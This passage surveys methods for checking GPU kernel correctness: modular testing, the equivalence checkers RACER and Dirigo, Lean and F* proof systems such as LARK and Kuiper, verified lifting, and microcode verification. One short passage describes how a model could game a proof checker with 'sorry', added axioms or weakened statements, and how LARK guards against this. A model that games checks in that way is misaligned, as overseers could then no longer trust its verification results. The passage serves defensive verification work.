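Multiplying out large formulas can take a long time. A faster way to compare them is to evaluate both at a random point using arithmetic modulo a prime number p, which has no rounding and no measure of how close two numbers are. It keeps only the remainder of each result after division by p, so there are just p different numbers. These form a finite field, in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero. For example, if p is odd, one half is (p + 1)/2, because doubling it gives p + 1, which leaves the remainder 1.

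Suppose the difference between the two formulas is a polynomial of degree d that is not zero modulo p. At a random point, it then vanishes with probability at most

d/p.

The difference in the rotary embedding, s₀(x₁ − x₂), has degree 2. It is zero only if s₀ = 0 or x₁ = x₂, each of which has probability 1/p. With p = 2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647, the probability of missing the bug is less than one in a billion. A matrix product also has degree 2, whatever the size of the matrices, so the same bound applies to each of its output cells. Tests with floating-point inputs don't guarantee this, because their inputs come from a narrow range and a small difference can be mistaken for rounding error.

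A GPU's floating-point instructions can't do modular arithmetic, so the tester needs a version of each program that uses modular arithmetic instead. *Mirage* (2024) describes a system that searches for fast combinations of tensor operations and uses modular tests to discard wrong ones. Mirage tests a graph of the operations before it chooses memory layouts, places barriers and generates the CUDA code, so the test would not reveal a missing barrier.

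The argument also covers division as long as no denominator is zero, because multiplying the difference by the denominators turns it back into a polynomial. To handle exponentials, which are harder, Mirage keeps two remainders for every number, one modulo p and one modulo a second prime q that divides p − 1. It replaces e^x with ω^x, where ω is a number whose q-th power is 1 modulo p. This preserves the rule e^x · e^y = e^(x+y). But the result of an exponentiation has no remainder modulo q, so a computation can't apply a second exponential to it.

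The guarantee also becomes much weaker. If the difference contains k different exponential terms, *Mirage* guarantees only that the probability of one test missing it is at most about 1 − 1/k. Reducing the probability that every test misses it to one in a billion then takes roughly 21·k tests, or about 21,000 for a thousand terms.

The argument fails completely for other operations. Numbers modulo p have no order, since −1 is the same number as p − 1, so comparisons are meaningless. This excludes ReLU and every use of a maximum, including the one that protects softmax from overflow. Square roots fail too, because half of the non-zero numbers modulo p have none and the others have two. Branches that depend on the data and operations on individual bits have no counterpart modulo p.

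A tool that uses this method may also give a much weaker guarantee than the theory allows. To run fast on a GPU, Mirage uses p = 227 and q = 113 and tests each candidate only once. For a polynomial of degree 2, the bound for a single cell is 2/227, or almost 1%. With exponentials, the theorem requires d·k⁴ < q, so it covers at most three terms. *Mirage* reports no wrong acceptances in practice and proposes a rigorous check for the final candidate. This seems adequate for a search, as long as someone runs the final check.

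### Whole launches with RACER

Volta's restriction to one block excludes many kernels in use. RACER, which Vu and Tan presented in 2026, executes every thread of every block in both programs and compares the complete output tensors. The two programs can divide the work among blocks differently, because the comparison doesn't depend on which block writes a cell. Each program can also consist of several launches that pass data through global memory.

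Proving every output cell separately would take too long, but most cells apply the same function to different inputs. Suppose RACER has already proved that the kernel's formula a_r equals the reference's formula b_r in cell r. For another cell c, it looks for a renaming τ of the input variables such that

a_c = τ(a_r) and b_c = τ(b_r).

Then a_c = b_c follows without further algebra. In a matrix product, τ replaces one row of the first matrix with another row, and one column of the second with another column. RACER guesses τ from the inputs that each cell uses. It accepts τ only if τ turns both old formulas into the new ones, so a wrong guess does no harm.

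For one linear-attention kernel, 16 proofs covered all 8,192 output cells. Across 40 equivalent kernels, reusing proofs cut the average time from 14.5 to 6.0 seconds. For tensors four times as large, symbolic execution takes up nearly all the remaining time, and reusing proofs doesn't shorten it.

RACER schedules threads much as Volta does, running each one until it exits or has to wait for others. It records all reads and writes between barriers and reports those that conflict. Data from an asynchronous copy becomes available only once the kernel has waited for the copy to finish. If several threads use atomic additions, which the hardware carries out one at a time, RACER collects them and adds them up at the next barrier or at the end of the launch. This is valid because the order doesn't affect an exact sum.

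RACER gives no verdict on kernels that its model of the GPU doesn't cover. These include kernels whose addresses or branches depend on the input data, and kernels that use some integer operations or synchronisation patterns. They also include kernels that use the old value returned by an atomic operation, since that value depends on the order in which threads perform the operation.

If RACER can execute both programs, it gives one of three verdicts. "Equivalent" means that it has proved every output cell equal. "Inequivalent" comes with numbers on which the two programs differ. Anything else is "Unknown". RACER first tries to simplify the difference to zero with a computer algebra system. If that fails, it substitutes fractions for the variables and calculates the difference exactly, or within guaranteed limits for functions such as square roots. A difference of zero at one point doesn't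 prove that the programs are equivalent, so RACER then uses Z3 to look for an input on which the formulas differ. Z3 is useful for finding differences at boundaries, such as when a kernel tests x ≥ λ and the reference tests x > λ.

### The 82 bugs

Vu and Tan ran RACER on 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source repositories. Their references were independent implementations, simple versions that a language model drafted under their direction, or the same kernel in another configuration. They found 82 distinct bugs in 23 libraries, of which 76 were new. By the time of the paper, 41 of the new bugs had been confirmed. Developers had fixed 29 and acknowledged 4, and independent contributors had supported the reports of the other 8. FlagGems accounts for 25 of the 82 bugs, but only 5 of its 23 new ones had been confirmed.

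Thirty of the bugs fall into four classes that tests tend to miss. Seven appear only for special input values. The hardshrink function, for example, should return zero when |x| ≤ λ and x otherwise. The version in the attorch library returns x when |x| is exactly λ, and random inputs almost never hit that value.

Another eleven depend on something that tests keep constant, such as old memory contents or the layout of a tensor. In a kernel from Triton-distributed, each block adds its partial sum to an output cell that has not been zeroed. If the cell held c before the launch, the result is s + c instead of the correct sum s. In a fresh process c may well be zero, in which case the test passes.

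Six kernels return the right output but also write to memory outside it. One of them, from the library flash-linear-attention, handles 4,096 numbers per block. Given a tensor of 64 numbers, it writes all 64 correctly and then overwrites the next 4,032 places in memory.

The last six of these bugs cause errors smaller than the tolerance, as in the FlagGems routine with the wrong sign. Of the 52 bugs outside the four classes, 40 are ordinary mistakes that a comparison with an independent reference would expose. For example, an attention kernel in attorch uses head 0's data for every head. Existing tests missed these 40 because they didn't reach the faulty code, contained the same mistake or left out the comparison. The other 12 are mostly out-of-bounds memory reads and data races.

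The table shows how many of these bugs other methods can find. The ideal tester is hypothetical. It tries every possible tensor input in a configuration that triggers the bug and checks the outputs against an independent reference.

| Class | Bugs | Ideal tester | compute-sanitizer | Volta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special input values | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory contents and other conditions that tests keep constant | 11 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
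| Writes outside the output | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Errors below the tolerance | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 52 | 40 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 82 | 47 | 18 | 9 |

Nobody could run the ideal tester, so Vu and Tan judged each bug individually. They assumed that the tester doesn't vary old memory contents or inspect memory outside the output, and they acknowledge that some other test might expose the remaining 35 bugs. The harness described earlier would probably catch several of them. Its marker values reveal a kernel that adds to old memory contents, and markers added after the output would reveal stray writes.

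The comparison also favours RACER because the set contains only bugs that it helped to find. It includes no overflow or loss of precision, which RACER can't detect, and no bugs that only the other tools would have found. RACER exposed 76 of the 82 bugs automatically, and Vu and Tan found the other six by reading the code of kernels with an Unknown verdict. Volta scored low mainly because unsupported instructions stopped it in 41 cases. The figures are good evidence that libraries in use contain bugs that their tests miss, but they don't show that RACER finds most of the bugs.

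RACER also left 21% of the 2,408 kernels undecided, refusing 499 and timing out on another 14 without any verdict. It classed 197 as bug candidates, including 23 with at least one Unknown result. For the remaining 1,698, it proved at least one configuration equivalent and found no sign of a bug in the others it tried. Each proof holds only for one set of tensor sizes and one launch configuration, so the kernel may still leave leftover elements unprocessed at other sizes.

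### All inputs for a few output cells

Biberstein and colleagues studied 6,988 kernels from Sakana's archive, all of them certainly machine-written. The kernels cover short sequences of operations, and all had passed differential testing. An ordinary test checks every output cell for a few inputs, whereas their tool, Dirigo, checks a few output cells for every possible input. It traces each chosen cell back to the inputs that affect it, then uses Z3 to check whether any values of those inputs make the kernel's result differ from the PyTorch reference's. The reasoning is that a bug may appear only on a rare input, but that such an input will usually produce errors in many cells.

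One of the kernels should add up 64 numbers, apply GELU and add a constant b. It combines the numbers in a tree but stops one step too early, which leaves out half of them. The two formulas are

GELU(S₆₄) + b and GELU(S₃₂) + b,

where Sₙ is the sum of n numbers. Each of these numbers is the smallest of 16 roughly normal values, so it is almost always negative. With the standard test inputs, both sums are so far below zero that GELU is nearly zero for either. In 400,000 simulated output cells, the two results never differed by more than 0.0005, while the test allows 0.01. A solver can choose larger inputs, for which the difference is obvious.

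Of the 600 faulty kernels that Dirigo found, 374 break the rules of GPU programming, for example through data races or misuse of warp instructions. The other 226 compute a different formula. Biberstein and colleagues confirmed each of these 226 faults by running both original programs on the solver's input. Dirigo exposed 218 of them in the first cell it checked, which supports the idea that such bugs affect many cells. NVIDIA's sanitizer reported a problem in 295 of the 600 kernels.

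The share of faulty kernels, 8.6%, is a poor estimate of how often models make such mistakes. The archive contains many near-copies, and 135 of the 226 wrong formulas come from only three tasks. Dirigo was also inconclusive for 3,047 kernels, or 44%, because they timed out or used unsupported features. It reported another 221 apparent differences that it couldn't reproduce on the real programs. Some of these may be real bugs, while others may come from gaps in its model of the GPU.

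For 3,341 kernels, Dirigo found no difference in the cells it had time to check, which could be as few as five. This is weaker evidence than a proof, since a bug may affect only a small part of the output. The two rarest bugs in the study affected about 0.3% and 0.1% of cells. Dirigo found them after checking 32 and 1,289 cells because it starts where mistakes are most likely, such as the first and last threads of the first and last blocks. When it checked cells in order instead, it still had not found one bug after 668 cells or the other after 9,083.

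Dirigo checked every cell of 1,646 kernels and found them all equivalent. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that a complete check with 40 threads on their workstation would take less than an hour for 58% of the kernels without a known bug, and seven years for the slowest.

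## Machine-checked proofs of whole kernels

The equivalence checkers in the previous section follow a fixed procedure and can't verify kernels that it doesn't cover. A proof assistant accepts any valid proof, however unusual, but someone has to write it. Experts wrote the long proofs for Amazon's cryptographic library, but language models can now write many such proofs.

### Why a model may write the proof

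In Lean, every step of a proof must follow from the assumptions, an earlier step or a theorem in the library, by one of a few fixed rules. Finding the steps can take many failed attempts, but checking them is mechanical, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote them. If a model's proof relies on a false claim about the kernel or a false lemma, some step won't follow and Lean rejects the proof.

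Repeated attempts at a proof are harmless, unlike repeated attempts at passing tests, because a sound checker never accepts a wrong proof. This holds only within the checker's assumptions, which a search can still exploit. For example, a search that rewards kernels for being fast and having a proof over the real numbers would favour softmax kernels that skip subtracting the row's maximum, which saves work but can cause overflow.

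A model could also cheat in the Lean proof itself by writing "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a claim without proof, by adding the claim as an axiom, or by proving an easier statement. LARK, which Zhang and colleagues presented in November 2026, guards against all three. It lists the axioms behind each finished theorem and accepts only Lean's three standard ones, which also exposes any use of "sorry". Fixed definitions generate the statement to be proved from the task description, so no agent can weaken it.

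### What LARK fixes before it sees a kernel

LARK's theorem has the form given in the section on specifications. Stating it in Lean requires a mathematical model of the GPU. A state of the model contains each thread's registers and position in the program, along with all the memory. Each register or memory cell either holds a value of a known type or is undefined.

Every operation is a rule for changing the state. For example, if a thread adds registers a and b into d, and both hold 32-bit floating-point values x and y, then d receives x + y and the thread moves to the next instruction. If either register is undefined or holds another type, the kernel faults. If a kernel can fault, no theorem can be proved for it. Misaligned addresses and results of NaN or plus infinity also count as faults. Minus infinity is allowed because kernels use it as the starting value of a running maximum.

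The model runs the threads of a block one after another, each until it reaches the next barrier, and faults if they stop at different places. It also faults if it reaches a limit on the number of steps, so the theorem establishes that the kernel finishes. A limit that is too low can only make the proof fail.

Zhang and colleagues wrote this model with the help of agents. A test program checks each operation's definition against a real GPU on random operands. They first built LARK for PTX. Adding CUDA took up to 39 person-days. Adding HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, then took about a third as many new lines.

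### Reading the kernel and ruling out races

A fixed program, the translator, converts the kernel's text into data that Lean can reason about. If the translator misread an instruction, Lean would prove a theorem about a different kernel. A second program therefore writes the data back out as text, and the result must match the original byte for byte. If the translator mistook an addition for a subtraction, for instance, the new text would contain a subtraction and the comparison would fail, unless the second program made the opposite mistake. The second program still has to be trusted, but for PTX it has only 320 lines, compared with the translator's 1,405.

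LARK then proves that the kernel has no data races, using the footprint condition from the section on races. The translator expresses each address as a polynomial in the thread number, loop counters and kernel parameters. It uses these polynomials to generate proofs that the footprints of different threads don't overlap, and Lean checks the proofs. This worked for all the benchmark kernels on PTX and CUDA. For five of ten kernels from public libraries, the translator couldn't describe at least one footprint this way, so an agent had to look for the proof.

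Race freedom justifies running the threads one at a time, as the section on races explains. Zhang and colleagues take this step from the published theory of parallel programs rather than proving it in Lean, so it is one of the assumptions their proofs rely on.

### Segmentation

At this point Lean has a flat program, which describes the kernel one instruction at a time. In the 300-line matrix multiplication with the missing barrier, described earlier, the main loop is a jump back to a label. A direct proof would have no loop index and would have to treat every position in the program separately.

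An agent therefore rewrites the flat program as a sequence of segments and indexed loops. For the corrected matrix multiplication, the main loop becomes roughly

for j < 16 do ( copy slab j; barrier; load part of A; for i < 4 do ( load part of B; multiply; multiply ); barrier ).

The inner loop replaces twelve separate instructions. The segments use the same operation definitions as before, so only the organisation is new. The agent may still have organised it wrongly. LARK therefore requires a proof that, for every permitted starting state s,

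F(s) = G(s),

where F is the flat program and G the segmented one. Either both fault or both end in exactly the same state. In two runs, GPT-6 Luna had made a real mistake in its segmentation, and this requirement caught it.

With an index, the agent can use induction. Let r and c be the row and column of an output entry. The agent can show that after j passes of the outer loop, the running total for that entry is

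T_j = Σ_{k<16j} A[r,k] · B[k,c].

After j passes, the total equals T_j, the sum of the products from the first j slabs. This holds for j = 0, when the total is zero. Each pass adds the 16 products of one slab, which turns T_j into T_{j+1}. After 16 passes, the total contains all 256 products, as the definition of the matrix product requires. In LARK, a model generates the statement about T_j and Lean checks it.

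The agent proves the remaining segments in the same way and combines them. If K(s) is the state in which the real parallel kernel ends and Out reads the output from it, then

Out(K(s)) = Out(F(s)) = Out(G(s)) = S(x).

The first equality follows from race freedom, the second from the segmentation proof and the third from the proofs of the segments.

After each failed attempt, the agent receives Lean's error messages. If the attempts run out, a second agent looks for the cause, which may be a hard proof, badly chosen segments or a faulty kernel. Three times, this second agent called a correct kernel faulty, and each time a third agent overruled it. Such a mistake could end a run early but not produce a false theorem.

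Segmentation seems to help on complicated kernels. On FlashAttention, Opus 5.5 used 172.5 million input tokens with segmentation and 222.5 million without it, because without segmentation it had to prove the same loop body again at each position in the program. On ReLU and a matrix product, GLM 5.3 did better without segmentation. The FlashAttention result covers only one hard kernel, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

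### What LARK proved, and at what cost

Zhang and colleagues tested LARK on 12 single operations and 5 fused ones from the KernelCraft benchmark. Every model had to verify the same machine-written kernels. The table shows how many of the 12 single-operation kernels each model proved, and the average number of input tokens per successful PTX proof.

| Model | PTX | CUDA | HIP | Input tokens per PTX proof |
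|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 315 million |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 | 6 | 6 | 715 million |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 3 | 3 | 148 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 3 | 446 million |

The last two models proved only the element-wise kernels, which are the easiest, so their averages aren't comparable with the others'. Opus 5.5 proved all five fused kernels, which include FlashAttention, while GLM 5.3 proved only one.

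No model proved the depthwise convolution correct, and the batched matrix product was proved only on HIP. On PTX and CUDA, both kernels have long chains of steps at which all the threads of a warp must synchronize, and the proof has to track the state through every one. The diagnoses attributed these failures to the difficulty of the proof, so, as with ProofWright, a failed proof is weak evidence that the kernel is wrong.

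Even trivial kernels take many tokens to prove. GLM 5.3 used 119 million input tokens to verify ReLU in PTX. Most of these tokens are earlier dialogue that the agent sends again at every turn. Providers mostly charge for them at a lower, cached rate. Including failed runs, GLM 5.3 cost $73 per proved kernel on PTX and CUDA. Opus 5.5 averaged 107 million input tokens on the harder fused kernels, so a stronger model can use fewer tokens.

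For a given model, token use grows roughly in proportion to the program's length. GLM 5.3 used 278 million input tokens on the PTX matrix product of about 300 lines. At the same rate, a 7,000-line kernel would take about 6.5 billion, although nobody has tried this and LARK would reject many such kernels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that verification keeps pace with generation. That seems fair for a kernel about to go into service, but a search may produce thousands of candidates, and using this many tokens to prove each one would make little sense.

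LARK also rejected all 42 mutants of verified ReLU, softmax and matrix-product kernels. It rejected 11 before calling any model, 10 because of a race, 18 because the diagnosing agent showed that they computed a different function, and 3 because they needed an assumption that the task didn't include. LARK had accepted the original kernels, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything.

The ten kernels from public libraries came from vLLM, SGLang, FlashInfer and two smaller projects. LARK proved nine, but only after Zhang and colleagues rewrote them. Most of the rewriting changed only the form of the code, but eight of the nine also differ from the originals in what they compute or accept, often in small ways such as using 32-bit instead of 64-bit indices. A much larger change affects a vLLM kernel that multiplies by weights stored in 4 bits. The verified version takes 16-bit weights instead, so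 its proof covers the matrix product but not the unpacking of the weights, which is where the original kernel differs most from an ordinary one.

The tenth kernel, a softmax from llm.c, has a harmless race. In its last pass, thread position k reads entry min(C − 1, k) of an output row with C entries. Positions past the end of the row all read the last entry, which another thread may be writing, and then discard the value. An agent found that thread 0 could read entry 50,256 while thread 80 was writing it. Finding this took 10 million input tokens, about a tenth of what a proof took. After a one-line change that made each thread read only the entry it would write, Opus 5.5 proved the kernel correct.

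### What a LARK certificate leaves open

LARK's certificates don't cover rounding or writes outside the memory the host program allocated, as the first section explains. The model also treats integers as unbounded and the GPU's approximate instructions as exact. LARK therefore also runs each kernel on a GPU and reports the test's tolerance next to the theorem. Running the kernel under compute-sanitizer can catch some of the stray writes.

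Each theorem also covers only one set of tensor sizes, though the tensors' starting addresses can vary. The matrix product theorem, for example, covers a 64 × 256 matrix times a 256 × 512 matrix, and any other size needs a new proof.

The most serious limit for fast kernels is that LARK doesn't support atomic operations, asynchronous copies, the newest matrix instructions, BF16 and 8-bit numbers, or two-dimensional blocks. Kernels for recent NVIDIA chips depend heavily on several of these features. NVIDIA's batched matrix product uses them and runs 1.3 times as fast as LARK's PTX version. Verified kernels aren't necessarily slow, though. On an H100, the PTX kernels were faster than the fastest vendor library on 11 of the 14 operations that had one, but all the sizes were small and each kernel ran for only a few microseconds.

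### Proofs for asynchronous kernels

*Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) covers many of the features that LARK rejects. Its model doesn't run the threads in a fixed order. Each read may at first return any value, and the thread continues with that value. NVIDIA's memory rules then exclude the combinations of reads and writes that can't happen, and the theorem must hold for all the rest.

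Suppose a memory cell contains 0, thread 0 writes 1 to it, both threads pass a barrier, and thread 1 reads the cell. The model initially allows thread 1 to read 0, 1 or 7. The rules exclude 7 because no write supplied it. They also exclude 0 because the barrier puts the write before the read, so thread 1 must read 1. This approach doesn't require threads to work on separate data between barriers, so it can handle kernels whose blocks take jobs from a shared counter. It also covers asynchronous copies and pipelines of several launches.

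Koska and colleagues verified 454 instructions with 34,034 lines of proof, or about 75 lines per instruction. A matrix product for Hopper chips accounts for half of those lines, at about 173 per instruction. The team wrote the kernels by hand and kept them simple, whereas compilers and language models produce more complicated code. The proofs are long, but each theorem covers every size that meets a few conditions, such as divisibility by 16.

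Koska and colleagues' model, like LARK, uses exact real numbers. They also assume that the kernel has no undefined behaviour, and their theorems cover only runs that finish. They prove that at least one run finishes, but this doesn't rule out another run that hangs.

### Proofs over floating-point numbers

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) prove that a CUDA kernel is equal to a PyTorch module over 32-bit floating-point numbers, including NaN, infinity, and positive and negative zero. A fixed program translates the PyTorch module into Lean, and another translates the CUDA kernel into an ordinary sequential program. An SMT solver first tries to prove that the two agree. If it can't, a language model continues the proof in Lean. Separately, VerCors checks the original kernel for races and memory errors, using annotations that the model wrote.

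Functions such as the exponential complicate these proofs because the floating-point standard doesn't fix how their results are rounded. Browne and colleagues treat the exponential as an unknown function f. The sigmoid specification is 1/(1 + f(−x)), and the kernel computes the same expression with the same f. The two are therefore equal whatever f returns, provided PyTorch and the kernel use the same exponential function. That is a reasonable assumption if both run on the same GPU with the same library, but it can fail if the PyTorch reference runs on a CPU.

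The table gives results for 30 KernelBench tasks, with up to five attempts at each. "Equal" means the proof of equality succeeded, "safe" means VerCors accepted the kernel, and "both" means the same attempt achieved both.

| Kernels | Tasks | Opus 5: equal / safe / both | GPT-5.6 Terra: equal / safe / both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element-wise | 11 | 11 / 11 / 11 | 6 / 11 / 6 |
| Matrix product | 8 | 8 / 5 / 5 | 8 / 6 / 4 |
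| Matrix product with further steps | 7 | 7 / 3 / 3 | 1 / 4 / 0 |
| Softmax and norms | 4 | 4 / 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 / 1 |
| Total | 30 | 30 / 23 / 22 | 18 / 23 / 11 |

The last number in each group matters most, because the equality proof is about the sequential translation, which matches the real kernel only if the kernel has no races. Opus 5 therefore fully verified 22 kernels, not 30. Many of the failures in VerCors were due to gaps in the annotations. For example, Opus 5's first kernel for one matrix product was already safe, but VerCors accepted it only after the model had added the array lengths.

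Some rejections revealed differences that don't appear in a proof over the real numbers. Opus 5 wrote a ReLU that returned zero if y < 0 and y otherwise. For y = −0 the comparison is false, so the kernel returned −0 where the specification requires +0. An ordinary test would miss this because the two zeros compare as equal, though dividing 1 by them gives infinities of opposite sign. GPT-5.6 Terra used a faster, less accurate exponential in one kernel. The translator represents the two exponentials as different unknown functions, so the proof failed and the model switched back. CUDA's maximum function ignores NaN, so a ReLU written with it would turn NaN into 0 and hide an earlier fault.

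Some of these rejections don't reflect a fault in the output. GPT-5.6 Terra used the same maximum function in its softmax, and all five of its attempts failed. Browne and colleagues call this a genuine discrepancy. The row maximum differs if the row contains a NaN, but the NaN also enters the sum of exponentials, so every output should be NaN in both versions. The prover also rejected a later ReLU by Opus 5 that agreed with the specification on every input, because it couldn't prove that the two forms were equivalent.

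Requiring exact equality also restricts the order in which a kernel may add. The specification of a matrix product adds the terms in a simple loop, so a kernel that splits the sum among threads would fail. PyTorch adds in an unspecified order, according to Martínez and Sorensen. A verified matrix product therefore matches the Lean definition but may differ from PyTorch's result in the last digits. The method suits element-wise kernels and special values better than fast reductions, for which someone would have to prove an error bound instead.

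Browne and colleagues' trust boundary is wider than LARK's in some places, because they trust the SMT solver's answers and the translation of CUDA into a sequential program. They chose tasks that their translators support and ran each model only once. On a single workstation without a GPU, the runs took 9 hours with Opus 5 and 14 hours with GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Writing the kernel in a language that carries proofs

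The systems above reconstruct an argument for code that already exists, whereas a programmer using Kuiper writes the argument together with the code. Kuiper is a library for F*, a programming language whose types can express detailed properties of a program. In the textbook matrix multiplication, the programmer states inside the loop that the variable `sum` holds the dot product of the first `l` entries. LARK's agents have to recover this kind of statement from the finished kernel. Once the verifier accepts the program, Kuiper translates it into CUDA.

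Martínez and Sorensen had agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 write Kuiper solutions for all 100 single-operation tasks in KernelBench. The agents first wrote a kernel, translated it into CUDA and ran KernelBench's test. At this stage they could fill gaps in a proof with "admit", which, like "sorry" in Lean, makes the verifier accept a step without proof. They wrote and proved the full specification only after the kernel passed, using the verifier's error messages as a guide. A text search then checked the code for any remaining "admit". Testing first makes sense because a test takes less work than a proof and can rule out a wrong kernel.

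All 100 solutions passed both the verifier and the test. ProofWright had proved equivalence for only 14 tasks from the same level, but it worked on existing CUDA code and had less human help. In the Kuiper project, a person planned the larger components, helped when agents were stuck and reviewed every result. A few proofs about which parts of the GPU can access which memory are still missing, and a small amount of simple host code is unverified. Users also have to trust F*, its SMT solver, the translation into CUDA and NVIDIA's compiler.

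Much of the success came from reuse. The mean squared error, for example, is computed by taking (a − b)² for each pair of numbers, adding up the results and dividing by n. Kuiper already had verified components for applying a function to each entry and for adding up an array, so the agent had to supply only the function and a short proof connecting the pieces. Three other loss functions then took about 60 lines each. One Kuiper proof can also cover many sizes, number types and memory layouts, whereas LARK needs a new proof for each size.

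The contracts are short enough to read, and reading them can reveal unexpected behavior. The contract for mean squared error allows the kernel to overwrite the array of predictions. PyTorch's version does not change its inputs, so this kernel would not be a safe replacement where later code needs the predictions.

For most of the tasks, the contract requires only that the output "approximates" the exact real result, which allows rounding errors of any size. Some contracts require exact floating-point equality, mostly for element-wise functions, maxima and minima. The paper counts 14 such contracts in its text and 22 in its appendix.

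A verified kernel can therefore fail a numerical test. The matrix multiplication that differed from PyTorch by 53.5 met its contract, and so did the version with Kahan summation that passed the test, so the test was more informative than the proof here. But a softmax kernel that skipped half of its outputs also passed the same benchmark's test, and that kernel could never satisfy a Kuiper contract.

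The generated kernels are slower than hand-tuned CUDA, though Martínez and Sorensen give no figures. The agents aimed for correctness first and often used several launches where a fused kernel would need one. The language, Kuiper, doesn't seem to be the cause, since its developers had earlier written verified matrix products competitive with cuBLAS.

### Proving afterwards or building the proof in

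Only a proof written afterwards can help with a kernel that already exists, whether it comes from a library or from a model trained to write CUDA. Writing the proof afterwards also lets the generator use any technique that the prover's formal model covers. Unlike Kuiper's proofs, LARK's don't depend on a CUDA compiler, because they apply to PTX, which is one step above machine code.

The drawback is that an agent has to reconstruct each kernel's structure separately after an optimiser has removed it, which takes a hundred million tokens or more. Changing the tile size may mean redoing much of that work. With Kuiper, the source keeps the structure, and one proof can cover all tile sizes. But generators have to learn a less common language, and they can't use a GPU feature until it has been added to Kuiper's library.

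For a new library that people will maintain for years, building the proofs in looks better. For a single very fast kernel from a long search, proving it afterwards is probably the only practical choice, provided LARK or a similar tool supports its instructions. Neither group reports results on the other's kernels, so we can't yet compare how much effort the two approaches take. Reusing lemmas might help with proofs written afterwards too. Browne and colleagues' system cleared its collection of lemmas after each task, and its agents proved the same fact about writing to an array in more than fifty runs.

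### Recovering a summary from the code

Segmentation recovers loops from a flat program. Verified lifting goes further and recovers a short description in a higher-level language, with a proof that the description matches the code. For example, it might turn a nested loop that multiplies and adds array entries into C = AB. This is useful when the reference is missing or doubtful, because a person can read the description and judge whether it matches the intended function.

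*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* describes several systems that lift sequential code into a summary of what it computes. STNG lifts Fortran loops, while Tenspiler and LLMLift lift C, C++ and Python. All three prove that the summary is equivalent to the original code. C2TACO only compares the two on random inputs, so its summary could be wrong on inputs it didn't test.

The difficult part is finding the summary, and language models can guide that search without being trusted. The system in *Guided Tensor Lifting* (2025) prompts a model for several guesses and uses them to estimate which building blocks are likely to appear in the answer. It then searches combinations of those blocks, starting with the likely ones. A wrong guess can still help if it contains some of the right parts. The system lifted 99% of a large set of benchmark programs in an average of 3.19 seconds.

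Lifting tools don't carry over directly to GPU kernels, where a summary of the code has to account for thousands of threads, shared memory and barriers. LARK might help with this. Once it has proved that a kernel has no races, it rewrites the kernel as indexed loops, which are close to the sequential code that lifting tools expect. Nobody has yet reported combining LARK with a lifting tool.

Lifting can also supply the operation definitions that such proofs depend on. *TensorLift* (2026) starts from the circuit design of an AI accelerator, recovers a description of what each hardware unit does to whole tensors, and proves that the description matches a bit-level model of the circuit. The proof for one multiplying unit takes about 25 milliseconds and covers every copy of that unit in the array. The last stage, which assembles the descriptions into complete instructions, has no such proof.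 For an open accelerator design, lifting could replace some of the definitions that LARK's developers had to write and test against hardware. NVIDIA doesn't publish its circuit designs, so the definitions for its GPUs are still based on documentation and measurements.

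## Checking microcode

Processor makers proved microcode correct long before language models could write code. *Formal Verification of the AAMP5 Microprocessor* (1995) describes how Collins, an avionics company, and the research institute SRI International specified and verified microcode for the AAMP5. In *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance*, Russinoff (1999) proved the square-root instruction of AMD's K5 correct using a formal description based on its microcode. The analysis led to a change in that microcode. The fullest public account of microcode verification seems to come from Centaur Technology, a Texas company that designed processors for x86, the instruction set of most PCs and servers.

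### From an instruction to micro-operations

*Verifying x86 Instruction Implementations* (Goel, Slobodova and colleagues, 2019) describes how such a processor handles an instruction. A decoder splits the instruction's 1 to 15 bytes into an operation, registers and constants, or raises an exception if the bytes are not a legal instruction. A translator then looks the instruction up in a table. The table holds the complete sequence of micro-operations for a simple instruction, but for a complicated one it holds a short opening sequence, called the prelude, and the address of a routine in the microcode store, a read-only memory on the chip. These routines can branch and loop. A scheduler sends the micro-operations to the execution units, sometimes in a different order.

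The instruction SHRD, for example, shifts one register to the right and fills the vacated places with the lowest bits of another. The table shows how one of Centaur's implementations shifts the register RCX by 16 bits and fills the vacated places from RDX. The numbers are hexadecimal, so 16 bits are four digits. The first row is the prelude, and the other rows come from the microcode store.

| Micro-operations | Result |
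|---|---|
| copy RCX to the internal register G2 and the shift amount to G3 | G2 = 0123 4567 89AB CDEF |
| build a mask that covers the lowest 16 bits | 0000 0000 0000 FFFF |
| AND the mask with RDX | 0000 0000 0000 7788 |
| shift G2 right by 16 bits and then left by 16 | 0123 4567 89AB 0000 |
| combine the last two results with OR | 0123 4567 89AB 7788 |
| rotate right by 16 bits and store in RCX | 7788 0123 4567 89AB |

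The last step moves the result into RCX by ORing a register with itself, where most programmers would write a move. Goel and colleagues explain that microcode programmers choose operations that finish sooner or leave the scheduler more freedom. They also have to use existing micro-operations, because adding a new one to the hardware is hard, and they write routines that serve several variants of an instruction. These practices make even human-written microcode difficult to read.

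Davis, Slobodova and Swords, in *Microcode Verification* (2014), give further reasons why microcode is hard to verify. The language has jumps but no loops, if-statements or data structures. The machine state includes everything a normal program can see, plus internal registers and scratch memories that exist only in one design. Documentation is scarce, and designers keep adding micro-operations during the project. Even after they freeze the hardware design, the microcode continues to change, because patching it becomes the preferred way to fix bugs. A proof therefore soon stops being useful unless engineers can quickly repeat it on the next version.

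### A model tied to the circuits

Proving a theorem about microcode requires an exact definition of every micro-operation. For s2n-bignum, people wrote the processor model from manuals and tested it against real chips. Centaur had the design as register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies what the circuits do in each clock cycle, so the team could derive much of its model from that code.

The model's list of routines comes from the same assembler that produces the contents of the microcode store. Davis and colleagues execute the translator circuit symbolically to find out how the processor expands each stored entry into micro-operations. The machine state is a record with a program counter, registers, scratch memories and a stack of return addresses. Each micro-operation is a function from one state to the next. For instance, one micro-operation adds 8 to the value in register g8 and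 puts the sum in g9.

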